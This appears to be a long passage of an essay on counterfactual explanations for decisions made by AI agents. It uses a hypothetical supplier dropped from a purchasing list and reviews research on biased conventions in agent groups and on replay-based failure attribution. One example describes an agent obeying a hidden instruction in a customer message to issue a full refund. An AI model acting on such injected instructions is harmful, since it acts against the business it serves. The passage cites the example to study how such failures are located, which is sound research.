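They think necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best, because one short statement covers many possible changes. None of the supplier's scores gives a necessary reason. For example, the supplier would still have lost its place if its price score had changed to 61. But suppose the case description records only whether the routine ran, and not the resulting cut-off. The only alternative is then that the routine didn't run, in which case the cut-off would have stayed at 65 and the supplier would have kept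 its place. "The routine ran" is now a necessary reason, and probably a more useful answer for the board than any number of points, but only because someone chose to describe the routine with a yes or a no.

### Changing an organization instead of an input

*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares two fields that use counterfactuals differently. In explainable AI, researchers take a fixed model, start from the result they want, and look for an input that would produce it. In causal inference, they start from an intervention, such as a new drug or policy, and estimate how it changes outcomes in the world. Raising a supplier's delivery score changes an input, while lowering the cut-off is more like a new policy because it changes the rule for every supplier.

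The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed treats the inputs as independent, so it can change one and leave the rest unchanged. They admit that this is naive but give two reasons for it. First, people can use such counterfactuals to check their data for errors, and one wrong entry need not affect another. Second, accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. The first reason holds for the supplier's complaint about its delivery score, because correcting a wrong entry doesn't change the price score or the rule.

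It works much less well for changes to the organization. The routine could undo a lower cut-off by raising it again, and reducing the weight of price to one sixth would have affected other suppliers. A rival with 80 on price and 62 on delivery would have averaged 65 instead of 71 and lost its place on the list. Much of causal inference assumes that treating one case doesn't affect the others, but this assumption fails when a routine limits the length of the list.

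Changes to roles and messages are even harder to assess. If one reviewer had asked which names were missing from the list, the others would have received a message they never actually saw, and they might have replied, changed their votes or asked for the full list. It's also unclear how to measure the size of such changes, such as whether one more email is a smaller change than one fewer reviewer. With only one department, there is no spread of similar cases to scale by, and changing one word in an agent's instructions could alter its work more than adding a page would.

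People who diagnose failures in groups of AI agents disagree about which steps caused them. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, independently read 289 logs of agents failing at general assistant tasks. They marked every step they thought had caused the failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent.

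In and colleagues think this happens because analysts have different ideas of how the work should have gone. In their illustration, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code. The analysts have different foils, so they object to different steps. This explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that every marked step made a difference. The experts judged by reading, and nobody changed the steps they marked to see whether the task would then have succeeded. Where only one expert marked a step, that expert may sometimes have been wrong.

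An earlier benchmark had recorded a single faulty step for each failure, and language models did little better than chance at finding it. In and colleagues blame the benchmark for counting other reasonable answers as wrong. In their own test, models had to rank steps by how many experts had marked them. On the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, where 1 is a perfect ranking and guessing scores 0.13. Combining models from different developers worked better than asking one model several times. (These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.)

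### Which answers should the board get?

A natural response to multiplicity is to report several counterfactuals. In an example that Pawelczyk and colleagues borrow from earlier work, a rejected credit applicant could have succeeded by going from five credit cards to three, by reducing a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or by having both a savings account and a retirement account. Listing all three helps because the applicant probably knows better than the lender which is easiest. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* recommends running several good methods and pooling their results to get more variety.

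Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders may refuse to give many counterfactuals, because enough of them would reveal the model. A board is entitled to know its own department's rule, so it doesn't face this conflict. Its problem is more likely to be the length of the list. The board would learn no more from all ten groups of three votes than from one of them, but it would learn a good deal from a list of four counterfactuals that included the cut-off and the price weight. Someone therefore has to choose which counterfactuals to list, and could leave out the embarrassing ones.

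The board's purpose can rule out many of the possible explanations, and it also affects how to measure the changes. Advice to the supplier should preferably measure changes by the effort they take. A complaint about a wrong delivery score needs no distance measure, because the only change that matters is from the recorded score to the true one.

But several counterfactuals can serve the same purpose. Either a cut-off of 66 or a price weight of one sixth would have corrected the department's treatment of this supplier, but the two changes would have affected the other suppliers quite differently. The board is then comparing policies, and it should care more about their consequences than about which change is smaller.

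Another approach is to report what the answers have in common. When several models fit the data, this can mean looking for changes that work under more than one of them. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank with three models, two of which reject an unemployed applicant while the third accepts. A majority vote rejects the applicant, but a counterfactual found for one of the rejecting models may fail under the other. The paper's method therefore chooses the decision and the counterfactuals together. It treats two models as in conflict if they disagree about the applicant, and a model and a counterfactual as in conflict if the change wouldn't work under that model. It then selects a group of models and counterfactuals without conflicts, so every change it offers works under every model in the group.

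Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, uses an algorithm to look for one change, within a fixed budget, that works under all the models. The algorithm alternates between finding a better change and giving more weight to the models under which the latest change works least well. In the example with two possible rules, changing the price score to 68 works under both. But such a change may not exist, either because it would exceed the budget or because no single input works under every model. In Jabbari's experiments, requiring a change to work under a more diverse set of models could substantially reduce the chance of success.

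The method of In and colleagues ranks steps by how many experts marked them, which also shows what the answers share. The ranking is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, but it is weaker as evidence about causes, because three people can make the same mistake and one person may notice something the others missed.

The four changes that would have saved the supplier have no single element in common, except that each closes the same gap: the supplier's average was 4 points below the cut-off. This fact fits in one line and is true under every distance measure. But it doesn't explain much, because it leaves open whether the board should look at the supplier's prices, its deliveries or the department's own rule. In a larger organization, there may not even be a single number that every successful change has to alter.

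A more modest remedy is to state the choices openly. Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions to answer before using a counterfactual, including what "similar" means in this context, why some facts may vary while others stay fixed, and whether the statement would still be true under another method of evaluating it. Stating the choices doesn't reduce the number of true answers, but in the supplier's case it would take only a sentence. The department could report that 8 more points on delivery was the smallest change to the supplier's own scores, relative to how much suppliers' scores vary, with the cut-off fixed at 70, and a director who read that would know to ask about the cut-off.

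## What if the outcome was chance, or would have happened anyway?

Each of the four changes would certainly have saved the supplier, because the department's rule involves no chance. But when language models do the scoring, the same records can get a different score on another day, so perhaps no change would have guaranteed the supplier's survival. An outcome can also be so firmly settled that no small change would have prevented it. In both situations, a director who asks what made the difference may hear that no single thing did.

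### Can anyone explain a coin toss?

Suppose an AI agent works out the delivery score by reading a pile of shipping records, and its scores vary from one reading to the next. This time it gave the supplier 72. If the department repeated the quarter 100 times with everything else the same, the results might look like this:

| Delivery score | Reruns out of 100 | With a cut-off of 65 | With a cut-off of 70 |
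|---|---|---|---|
| below 70 | 20 | loses its place | loses its place |
| 70 to 79 | 42 | keeps its place | loses its place |
| 80 or more | 38 | keeps its place | keeps its place |

The supplier loses its place in 62 of 100 reruns at a cut-off of 70, and in 20 of 100 at 65.

Lewis saw a dilemma in explaining chance events. People do it all the time, and if current physics is right, most events are to some extent matters of chance. Yet when something happens by chance, there seems to be no reason why it happened rather than something else. He resolved this by distinguishing plain why-questions from those with a "rather than". We answer a plain question by giving information about the event's causal history, and chance events have causal histories like any others. The supplier's includes its price score, the raised cut-off and an agent whose scores vary. To answer a "rather than" question,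 we have to say where that history differs from the one the foil would have had. If the scoring really is a matter of chance, everything up to the moment of scoring is the same whether the agent gives 72 or 85, so there is no difference to report. Lewis held that this is true whatever the probabilities are, so even a 99 percent chance of losing its place would not explain why the supplier lost it rather than kept it.

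Peter Railton proposed answering the plain question about a chance event by deriving the event's chance from the laws and the circumstances, and then adding that the event happened. For example, an atom of radon-222 has a 50 percent chance of decaying within 3.825 days, and this one decayed. Lewis preferred this to Carl Hempel's earlier account, on which nobody can explain an improbable event, but he thought Railton's answer still gives only a small part of the causal history. *The Explanation of Chance Events* objects that a chance event can have an informative explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason, if its chance was already fixed at some earlier time.

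(Computers usually imitate chance with a sequence of numbers calculated from a starting number, the seed. Strictly speaking, then, a different seed could be the difference between a run that gives 72 and one that gives 85. But a board could do nothing with the news that the seed was 4117 rather than 4118, so for its purposes the score might as well be a coin toss.)

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls the position that Lewis took an "untenable compromise". If we can explain chance events at all, he argues, we can also explain why they happened rather than their alternatives. His test for whether a factor X is relevant to "why E rather than A?" is whether

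P(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ P(E | E or A)

In words, we assume that one of the two happened and ask whether learning X changes the probability that it was E. The supplier must either lose its place or keep it, so here we only need to ask whether learning the cut-off changes the probability that it lost its place. If cut-offs of 65 and 70 were equally likely beforehand, that probability was 41 percent, and learning that the cut-off was 70 raises it to 62 percent. The cut-off is therefore relevant, even though it didn't make the loss certain.

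Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, points out that Hitchcock's test treats fact and foil alike. Whatever changes the probability of losing the place also changes the probability of keeping it. If the supplier had been lucky and kept its place at a cut-off of 70, the test would count the raised cut-off as relevant to why it kept its place rather than lost it, which sounds wrong.

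Sober therefore requires a cause that makes the fact more probable than the foil. Suppose someone draws a green ball at random from an urn in which 20 percent of the balls are green and the rest are red. Sober accepts that the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red. By this standard, the department's cut-off of 70 explains why the supplier lost its place rather than kept it, since it loses its place in 62 reruns and keeps it in 38. If the supplier had lost its place at a cut-off of 65, where this happens in only 20 reruns, the cut-off would not have explained why it lost its place rather than kept it.

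Sober's requirement is a better test of when to say "rather than", but it can leave out information a board needs. If the supplier would have lost its place in 5 of 100 reruns at a cut-off of 60 and in 20 of 100 at a cut-off of 65, raising the cut-off would have quadrupled its risk. The supplier would still have been more likely to keep its place than lose it, so by Sober's standard the higher cut-off could not explain a loss. A board that kept losing good suppliers this way would still want to know that the higher cut-off had increased the risk.

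### Changing the odds

The board doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle this. It can ask what would have changed the outcome's probability, and by how much, instead of what would have reversed the outcome. Lowering the cut-off to 65 would have reduced the supplier's risk from 62 percent to 20 percent. Making the scoring agent give 72 every time would have raised the risk to 100 percent, because only a lucky reading could have spared the supplier at a cut-off of 70.

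These figures are estimates from a limited number of reruns. With 100 reruns, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the 62% estimate and 4 for the 20% estimate, so the 42-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. With only 10 reruns, the standard error of the 62% estimate would be about 15 points, and the board could easily mistake a likely outcome for one with even odds.

Whether something raises or lowers a probability also depends on what it is compared with. In Hitchcock's example, a golfer who slices the ball is less likely to get a hole-in-one than if she had hit it squarely, but more likely than if she hadn't swung at all. He thinks neither comparison is the objectively correct one. Likewise, the cut-off of 70 raised the supplier's risk compared with a cut-off of 65, but lowered it compared with 75.

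The answer also depends on what the director already knows. If she knows that the agent gave 72, she can say that a cut-off of 65 would certainly have saved the supplier this time. If she knows only that the supplier lost its place, its case could match any of the 62 reruns in which that happened. The lower cut-off would have saved it in 42 of those, so the probability that it would have saved this supplier is 42/62, or about 68 percent. For next quarter, when the agent will read new records, she has only the overall counts of 62 losses under the current cut-off and 20 under the lower one. The 68 percent also assumes that the agent would have given the same score under either cut-off, which these counts can't confirm. Checking that would require restoring one particular run and changing only the cut-off.

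### When many histories end the same way

If the agent had given this supplier 85, the list would have been one name longer, and the routine might have raised the cut-off again and removed another supplier. In nearly every rerun, some supplier near the bottom of the list loses its place, and the day's scores determine which one. Bad luck may therefore explain why this supplier was removed rather than another, but not why any supplier was removed.

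Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended explanations that fit outcomes of this sort. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks as the water in it boils. We could explain the crack by identifying the molecule that struck the glass hard enough and in the right place, or by citing the temperature of the water. If that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have cracked the glass, since at that temperature a great many molecules were moving fast enough. Identifying the molecule gives us more information about what actually happened, while citing the temperature gives us information about what would have happened in other possible histories. Jackson and Pettit thought that we can want either kind of information and that neither makes the other redundant.

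Lewis made room for something similar. To explain why struck matches light in general, he says, is to describe what their many causal histories have in common, such as friction, small hot spots and the release of oxygen. For the purchasing department, what the possible histories have in common is the routine. (Haslanger counted this kind of stability in favor of structural explanations.)

Learning that no small change would have mattered is informative because it rules out some explanations. Lewis gives the example of someone asking why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead. The answer "just coincidence" gives no cause, but it rules out a plot, which is probably what the questioner wanted to know about. Similarly, if a board learns that changing any single score, vote or email would still have left the approved list short, it can stop looking for the slip that shortened it.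 It can also expect another short list next quarter, and it knows that replacing one reviewer won't help.

A claim that an outcome would have happened anyway depends on which changes were considered, so a director who hears one should ask what else was allowed to vary. The reviewers' 5 to 0 approval would have survived any one or two changed votes, but not three. Switching off the routine would have kept the list long, though that may be a very small change to whoever runs the software.

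### Preferences that no agent started with

Nobody can tell from a single occurrence whether an outcome was due to chance or bound to happen. But researchers can run a group of language-model agents many times from the same starting point and count how often it reaches the same outcome.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli did this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents from a group of 24 each name one of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions and tries to maximize its own score. Its instructions don't mention a group, and the letters appear in a new random order each time. The researchers ran the game up to 40 times with each of four models.

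The groups came to agree on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for every model except the oldest, Llama 2. No agent was choosing a letter for the group, so the agreed letter is an outcome that no one decided. Some letters won much more often than others, although all ten were equally good and so should have won about equally often. Agents running two of the models, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had shown no significant preference among the ten letters when tested alone with no history.

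To see where the preference came from, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to the letters Q and M and tracked Llama 3.1 agents from one interaction to the next. In their first interaction, agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is not a statistically significant preference in 10,000 trials. In the second they chose M 48.7 percent of the time, which was also not significantly different from half. In the third, M rose to 56.3 percent, and from then on each success with M made further successes more likely.

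The agents reacted differently to histories that were mirror images of each other. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8 percent of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped went back to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. The agents were unbiased only in the sense that an agent with no history showed no preference. Every copy of the model already responded unevenly to its past, but it acquired a past only by interacting with others in a group. This uneven response explains why M rather than Q usually won, though a test of one agent at the start would have missed it.

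### Did the models recognize the game?

The large scientific literature on the naming game was probably in the language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply have been reproducing published results. They gave 14 models a description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would end up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether a group developed a convention or reproduced one from its training data. They also object that the simulation's code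 makes an agent keep the last word that matched, so later matches on that word are trivial.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that recognizing the game wouldn't be enough to bring a group to agreement. They asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. A player who believes that should stick with the first letter that works. But if every agent did so, pairs that had settled on different letters would never agree, and the group would stay divided. They make the same argument about keeping the last matching letter, which helps a pair but can hinder a group. They add that some Llama 3.1 groups switched, without any prompting, from a letter everyone had agreed on to another, which a player following the textbook would not do.

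The reply is convincing about the choice of M. Having read about coordination games may explain why agents repeat what worked, and so part of why groups agree at all, but no textbook says they should agree on M. Training data may still have had something to do with M, since training is the obvious source of the lopsided habit. Barrie and Törnberg would be satisfied by a game that no model could have read about, but they admit that it is hard to invent one that is also worth studying. They add that people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook result in coordination games.

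For a board, the origin of the habit matters less than whether it changed the outcome. If a department's agents preferred certain suppliers because of something they had read, the other suppliers would still lose their places as a result.

### From luck to near-certainty

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, asked how such results depend on the size of the group. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman". An agent that remembers up to five interactions with two words can have 1,365 histories. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing each word after each history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups, which made groups of thousands practical to run.

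They first ran groups of 24 agents 1,000 times for each model and word pair, and recorded the share of runs that settled on each word. Groups sometimes exaggerated their members' existing preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference when their members had none. Given "her" and "his", Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups tended toward "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups tended toward "his", although agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences when tested alone.

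Then they varied the size. GPT-4o agents have no clear preference between "White" and "African" at the start, and a small group settled on "African" in 62.6 percent of runs. In successively larger groups the share rose to 72.0 percent, 98.1 percent and finally 100 percent. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". (Large Llama 3.1 groups sometimes failed to agree at all on two of the pairs.)

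In a small group, a few early matches can carry a word to victory before the model's habits have much effect. In a very large one, such accidents average out. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of an infinitely large group with the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i who meets one with history j ends up with history k. Although the equation contains probabilities, it is deterministic, so we can calculate all the later shares from the starting ones.

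The two difficulties are therefore ends of one scale. If a small group settles on "White" rather than "African", there may be little to say about why, except that this was the less likely result and the early matches happened to favor it. If a huge group settles on "African", the early matches hardly matter, and the model's habits and the group's size explain the result.

Agents that never change their choice can overturn even a convention that no accident would have upset. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had long agreed on one of two letters and added agents that always played the other. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on.

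### Debates with the noise turned down

Organizations rarely ask agents to match letters, but they do ask them to debate. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied groups in which each agent gives an answer, sees the others' answers and then revises its own. Okawa varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and borrowed a model from the physics of magnets to predict the effect. If we count one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and m is the group's average, then in simplified form

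m(t + 1) = tanh[(λz·m(t) + h)/T]

Here t is the round, λ is how strongly agents conform, z is how many other agents each one sees, h is each agent's own bias, and T is the temperature. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1.

Suppose the agents have no bias and 55 percent of a large group happens to favor one answer, so that the lead, m, is 0.1. If λz/T is 0.5, the lead halves to 0.05 in the next round and soon disappears. If λz/T is 2, the lead grows to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 over the next three rounds and levels off at about 0.96, when nearly all the agents agree. The turning point is 1, and above it even a slight bias shared by all the agents can decide which answer takes over.

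Okawa tested this with eleven models on two tasks with no right answer: choosing between the symbols O and I, and assigning jobs to Jane or John. In the experiments that varied both temperature and bias, she nudged the models toward one answer by a known amount. As predicted, a strong bias alone produced near-unanimity, and at low temperatures a weak bias was often enough. Because the groups were small, the change was gradual rather than abrupt.

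Something similar happened in a more realistic task, in which ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended stock portfolios over seven rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, an initial lean toward American stocks became a consensus within one or two rounds. At 0.8 and above, the groups were better at resisting that lean. Returns were also worse at temperatures below 0.5.

A company might well choose a low temperature to keep its agents consistent. It could then get the same biased answer nearly every time, and no single agent's remark would have changed that answer. Okawa found that mixing models helped. As she varied the bias, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three identical agents and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups.

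Carrying such figures from one organization to another would be risky. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied how often agents were linked to others who already agreed with them, how evenly the two sides were split, and which of two models the agents used. Groups with more links between the two sides generally agreed more easily, but the two models behaved differently on comparable networks, so neither the network nor the model alone explained the results. They ran each arrangement ten times, enough to notice a large effect but not to tell 62 in 100 from an even chance. A board that wanted figures like the 62 and the 20 would have to measure them in its own department, with its own agents, and again whenever it changed the model.

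## Can the alternative be run instead of imagined?

A replay restores an earlier state of an AI system, changes one thing and runs the system forward again. If the department saved its files and everything its agents had read and written, an engineer could load them as they stood before the vote, change the list, and let the agents carry on with no memory of the first vote. Human reviewers couldn't be tested this way, because they would remember it. A replay lets a board test a claim about what would have happened, provided that the restored department behaves like the original.

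### Running the quarter again

Suppose the board wants to know whether the vote would have gone differently if the reviewers had seen the names of the dropped suppliers. The engineer restores the department to the moment before the reviewers received the list and checks the files and messages against the record. The engineer then adds the names, changes nothing else, and lets the agents continue on their own, so every later message and vote is new. The engineer repeats this many times, and also runs the department many times from the same moment without adding the names.

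The board needs the unedited replays because agents can act differently on a second try even when nothing is changed. If the reviewers rejected the list in 40 of 100 replays with the names and in 3 of 100 without them, the names raised the chance of rejection by 37 percentage points. Canale and Soulis (2026) call the unedited replays a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They took AI agents that had repeatedly failed office tasks, restarted them from random steps with their own original actions, and found that 27.7 percent of the runs succeeded. Someone who had made a useless change at those steps could have credited it with these successes.

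*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five kinds of change an engineer could make: letting the agent choose its action again, forcing a particular action, replacing the information a tool returned, editing the history the agent sees, and swapping the model. Adding the names to the message edits the history, and keeping the cut-off at 65 forces an action.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that how faithful a replay must be depends on the question. To find out what would have happened to this supplier in this quarter, the engineer needs an exact replay, in which every chance event comes out as it did before. The scoring agent then gives the supplier 72 on delivery again, for an average of 66, unless the change affects that score. The director could lower the cut-off to 65 in such a replay and check whether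 the delivery score would still have been 72. The counts of 62 and 20 losses in 100 could not show this.

To find out how much the cut-off affects the odds, the engineer can instead run many replays each way and compare the proportions. No replay has to match the original run, but the restored department must vary the way the real one does.

Even if a run can be replayed exactly, the random numbers soon stop matching after a change. Shah notes that it is hard to keep them the same in both versions once the agents are reading different text. For example, if the added names make one reviewer write a longer reply, that reply uses more random numbers and the next reviewer gets different ones.

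### Finding the decisive step by reading the log

Computer scientists use the term failure attribution for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure in a group of AI agents. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the usual definition formally. An agent's action is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the root cause is the earliest decisive error.

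This definition is a counterfactual explanation with success as the foil, but many methods never make the correction. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model reads the log and names an agent and a step. Other models review that answer and vote, with votes weighted by confidence, and the researchers use the results to train the first model. The researchers acknowledge that the system "does not execute" the correction but estimates its effect by reasoning about the log.

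*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to a replay. A model corrects the errors in the log up to a certain step, leaves the rest as it was, and works out what the outcome would have been. But the real agents wrote the later messages in reply to the uncorrected ones, and might have answered the corrected messages differently.

Wang, Wu and colleagues' method turns the log into a graph of which steps depended on which, and uses the graph to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. On logs from hand-built systems, it named the right agent in 77.59 percent of cases but the right step in only 29.31 percent. On logs from systems assembled by an algorithm, the figures were 76.80 and 52.00 percent. These percentages measure agreement with labels given by people who had also only read the log. The labels come from the same benchmark that In and colleagues criticized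 for accepting one answer per failure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases in *DoVer* and considered 14 of the labels uncertain.

A log can also mislead its reader about where a failure arose. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines 102 failures of AI agents. Human labelers traced 56 of them to the software between the model's command and its execution, which made the computer do something other than what the model had commanded. A language model that read the logs attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model. Replays also missed many of the software faults, because replays change whole steps and these faults occurred within a single step.

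### Making the correction and continuing

One way to be sure of a cause is to introduce it deliberately. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), researchers replayed successful agent runs exactly up to some step and inserted an error there, producing 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks. The original success is the foil, and the inserted error is the known difference, much as Lipton's difference condition requires. A weakness of this method is that inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make by themselves.

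Ma and colleagues studied failures that agents had produced on their own. In their system, DoVer, a language model splits the log into attempts, guesses where each attempt went wrong, and rewrites the plan or a message at that point. The agents then continue from a saved state, three times for each change. The edited runs succeeded 17.6 percent of the time on the harder web-research questions, 27.5 percent on easier ones and 49 percent on math problems. The agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably give different figures. Ma and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original failure rather than with unedited replays, so some of these runs might have succeeded without the edit.

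The replays also refuted some guesses and left others undecided. In one failure, the model suggested that an agent looking up a train timetable had not opened a data file. The agent had already opened it, and when told to open it again, it still got the answer wrong. In another, the model told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time, so the replay did not test the guess. Of 99 guesses about one set of questions, replays confirmed 16, partly confirmed 5, refuted 21 and left 57 undecided.

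Shah's method has the agent choose again at one step and continue the run from there, repeats this many times, and measures how often the outcome changes. This requires no guess about the correct action. But choosing again at an early, irrelevant step also leads to new choices at every later step, including the one that mattered. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically clear effect. In his example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to comply, issues the refund and then writes a polite confirmation. The method is meant to identify the decision to comply, since the later steps only carry it out.

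Shah tested this only on small artificial models with a known cause. In one model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Using Shapley values to divide the effect among the steps gave those two 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but real agents may be much messier.

Canale and Soulis ran a more demanding test in October 2026. Small language models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop, and the researchers collected 62 failures that recurred reliably. They gave each failed run, which averaged 66 steps, to 13 frontier models, two of which had produced some of the failures. Each model had to choose one step and replace the action taken there. The original agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from its original one. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised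 the success rate by 51.3 points and the weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 32.3, though none of the differences between models was statistically significant. Five of the 62 failures were not fixed by any model.

In one run, the agent failed because of an email to a customer about compensation. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five under the placebo. Two models instead made the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, and it succeeded in three of five, compared with none. Another model changed a refund amount, which reduced the successes from three in five to none. Reading the three proposals would not have shown that two helped and one did harm.

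| Source | What happens at the suspected step | Result | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | a model reasons about a correction | right step in 29 to 52 percent of cases | human labels |
| Ma and colleagues | a model rewrites a message or plan, and the agents continue | success in 18 to 49 percent of runs | the original failure |
| Shah | the agent chooses again | finds the planted causes | small artificial models |
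| Canale and Soulis | a model replaces one action, and the agent continues | success rate up by 32 to 51 points | unedited replays |

A successful repair doesn't have to be at the root cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 would fix the refund, and so would making it pay the right amount at step 40. The root cause is usually defined as the earliest step where a correction works, so only step 5 qualifies. A board trying to improve future refunds would probably also prefer step 5, but if it wants to know where a final check would have helped, it should look at step 40.

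Explaining a failure can also be easier than preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when its input included the full run and the fact that the run had failed. It raised the rate by 30.6 points when it monitored the same runs live and could intervene once. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between the two.

### When no single step is decisive

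In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from many points in each failed run. If Vₜ is the probability of success when the agent continues from step t, then Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ is the loss at step t. A failed run ends with a probability of 0, so the losses, minus any recoveries, add up to the probability of success at the start.

In 17 of the first agent's 47 failed runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss. In one of these, a harmless-looking search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a program, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none in 32. In the other 30 runs, the loss was spread over more steps, so there may be no single step that caused the failure.

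Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. The probability of success did not drop at 66 percent of the marked steps, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. The researchers estimate that restarting the agent once its measured probability of success had clearly dropped would raise its success rate from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting it at a step marked by a model would lower the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

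This precision required an average of 331 restarts per curve, and simulations suggested that even the full procedure would find the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time.

Restarting without changing anything can also detect only steps that might have gone differently by themselves, which is a limitation that matters for outcomes without a decider. Suppose the routine always raises the cut-off to 70 before the scoring agent reads the shipping records. The supplier then keeps its place in 38 of 100 replays whether the engineer restarts the department before or after the routine runs, because the cut-off is 70 in every replay. Once the agent gives 72 on delivery, the supplier's average is 66 and the figure drops to 0. This method therefore attributes the whole loss to the delivery score and none to the routine, although switching the routine off would let the supplier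 keep its place in 80 of 100 replays.

The same thing happens when an agent always fails. The first agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of the 150 coding tasks, and Shen and colleagues treat such tasks as having nothing to locate. Explaining such an outcome requires changing the arrangement, the agent or the task itself.

### Identical snapshots, different runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring a saved state is enough to reproduce a particular run. They used a benchmark in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools, and they made the tools fail at random, 5 percent of the time in one condition and 20 percent in another. A script given the answers in advance, rather than a language model, made the calls and retried whenever a tool failed. The researchers saved the state of the task at 24 points, restored it, and compared what followed with the live run.

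The restored states were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones. When the researchers started five copies of each restored state with the same random seed, the copies behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the live run in 9 of 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the higher one.

The copies differed from the live run because the snapshot did not record how much of its random sequence the live run had already used. The copies all started again from the beginning of the sequence, so they agreed with one another but drew different random numbers from the live run. At the two failure rates, they differed from the live run 38 and 83 percent of the time, hardly better than the 45 and 84 percent or so expected from runs with unrelated random numbers. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 copies matched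 the live run at both failure rates.

An engineer who compared the restored department only with other restored copies would therefore have missed the problem. The mistake could also spoil a comparison of proportions. If every replay starts with the same seed, 100 replays may be the same run repeated 100 times, and a supplier with a 62 percent risk of losing its place could appear to lose it always or never. Comparing proportions such as 62 and 20 percent requires replays with different seeds, while reproducing this quarter requires the saved position.

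The practical importance of such divergences is unclear. The final grades never differed, because the script kept trying until the tools worked, so matching final results are poor evidence of a faithful replay. A language model might react to a failed tool by giving up or trying something else, and the differences could then grow, but the experiment can't show whether that happens.

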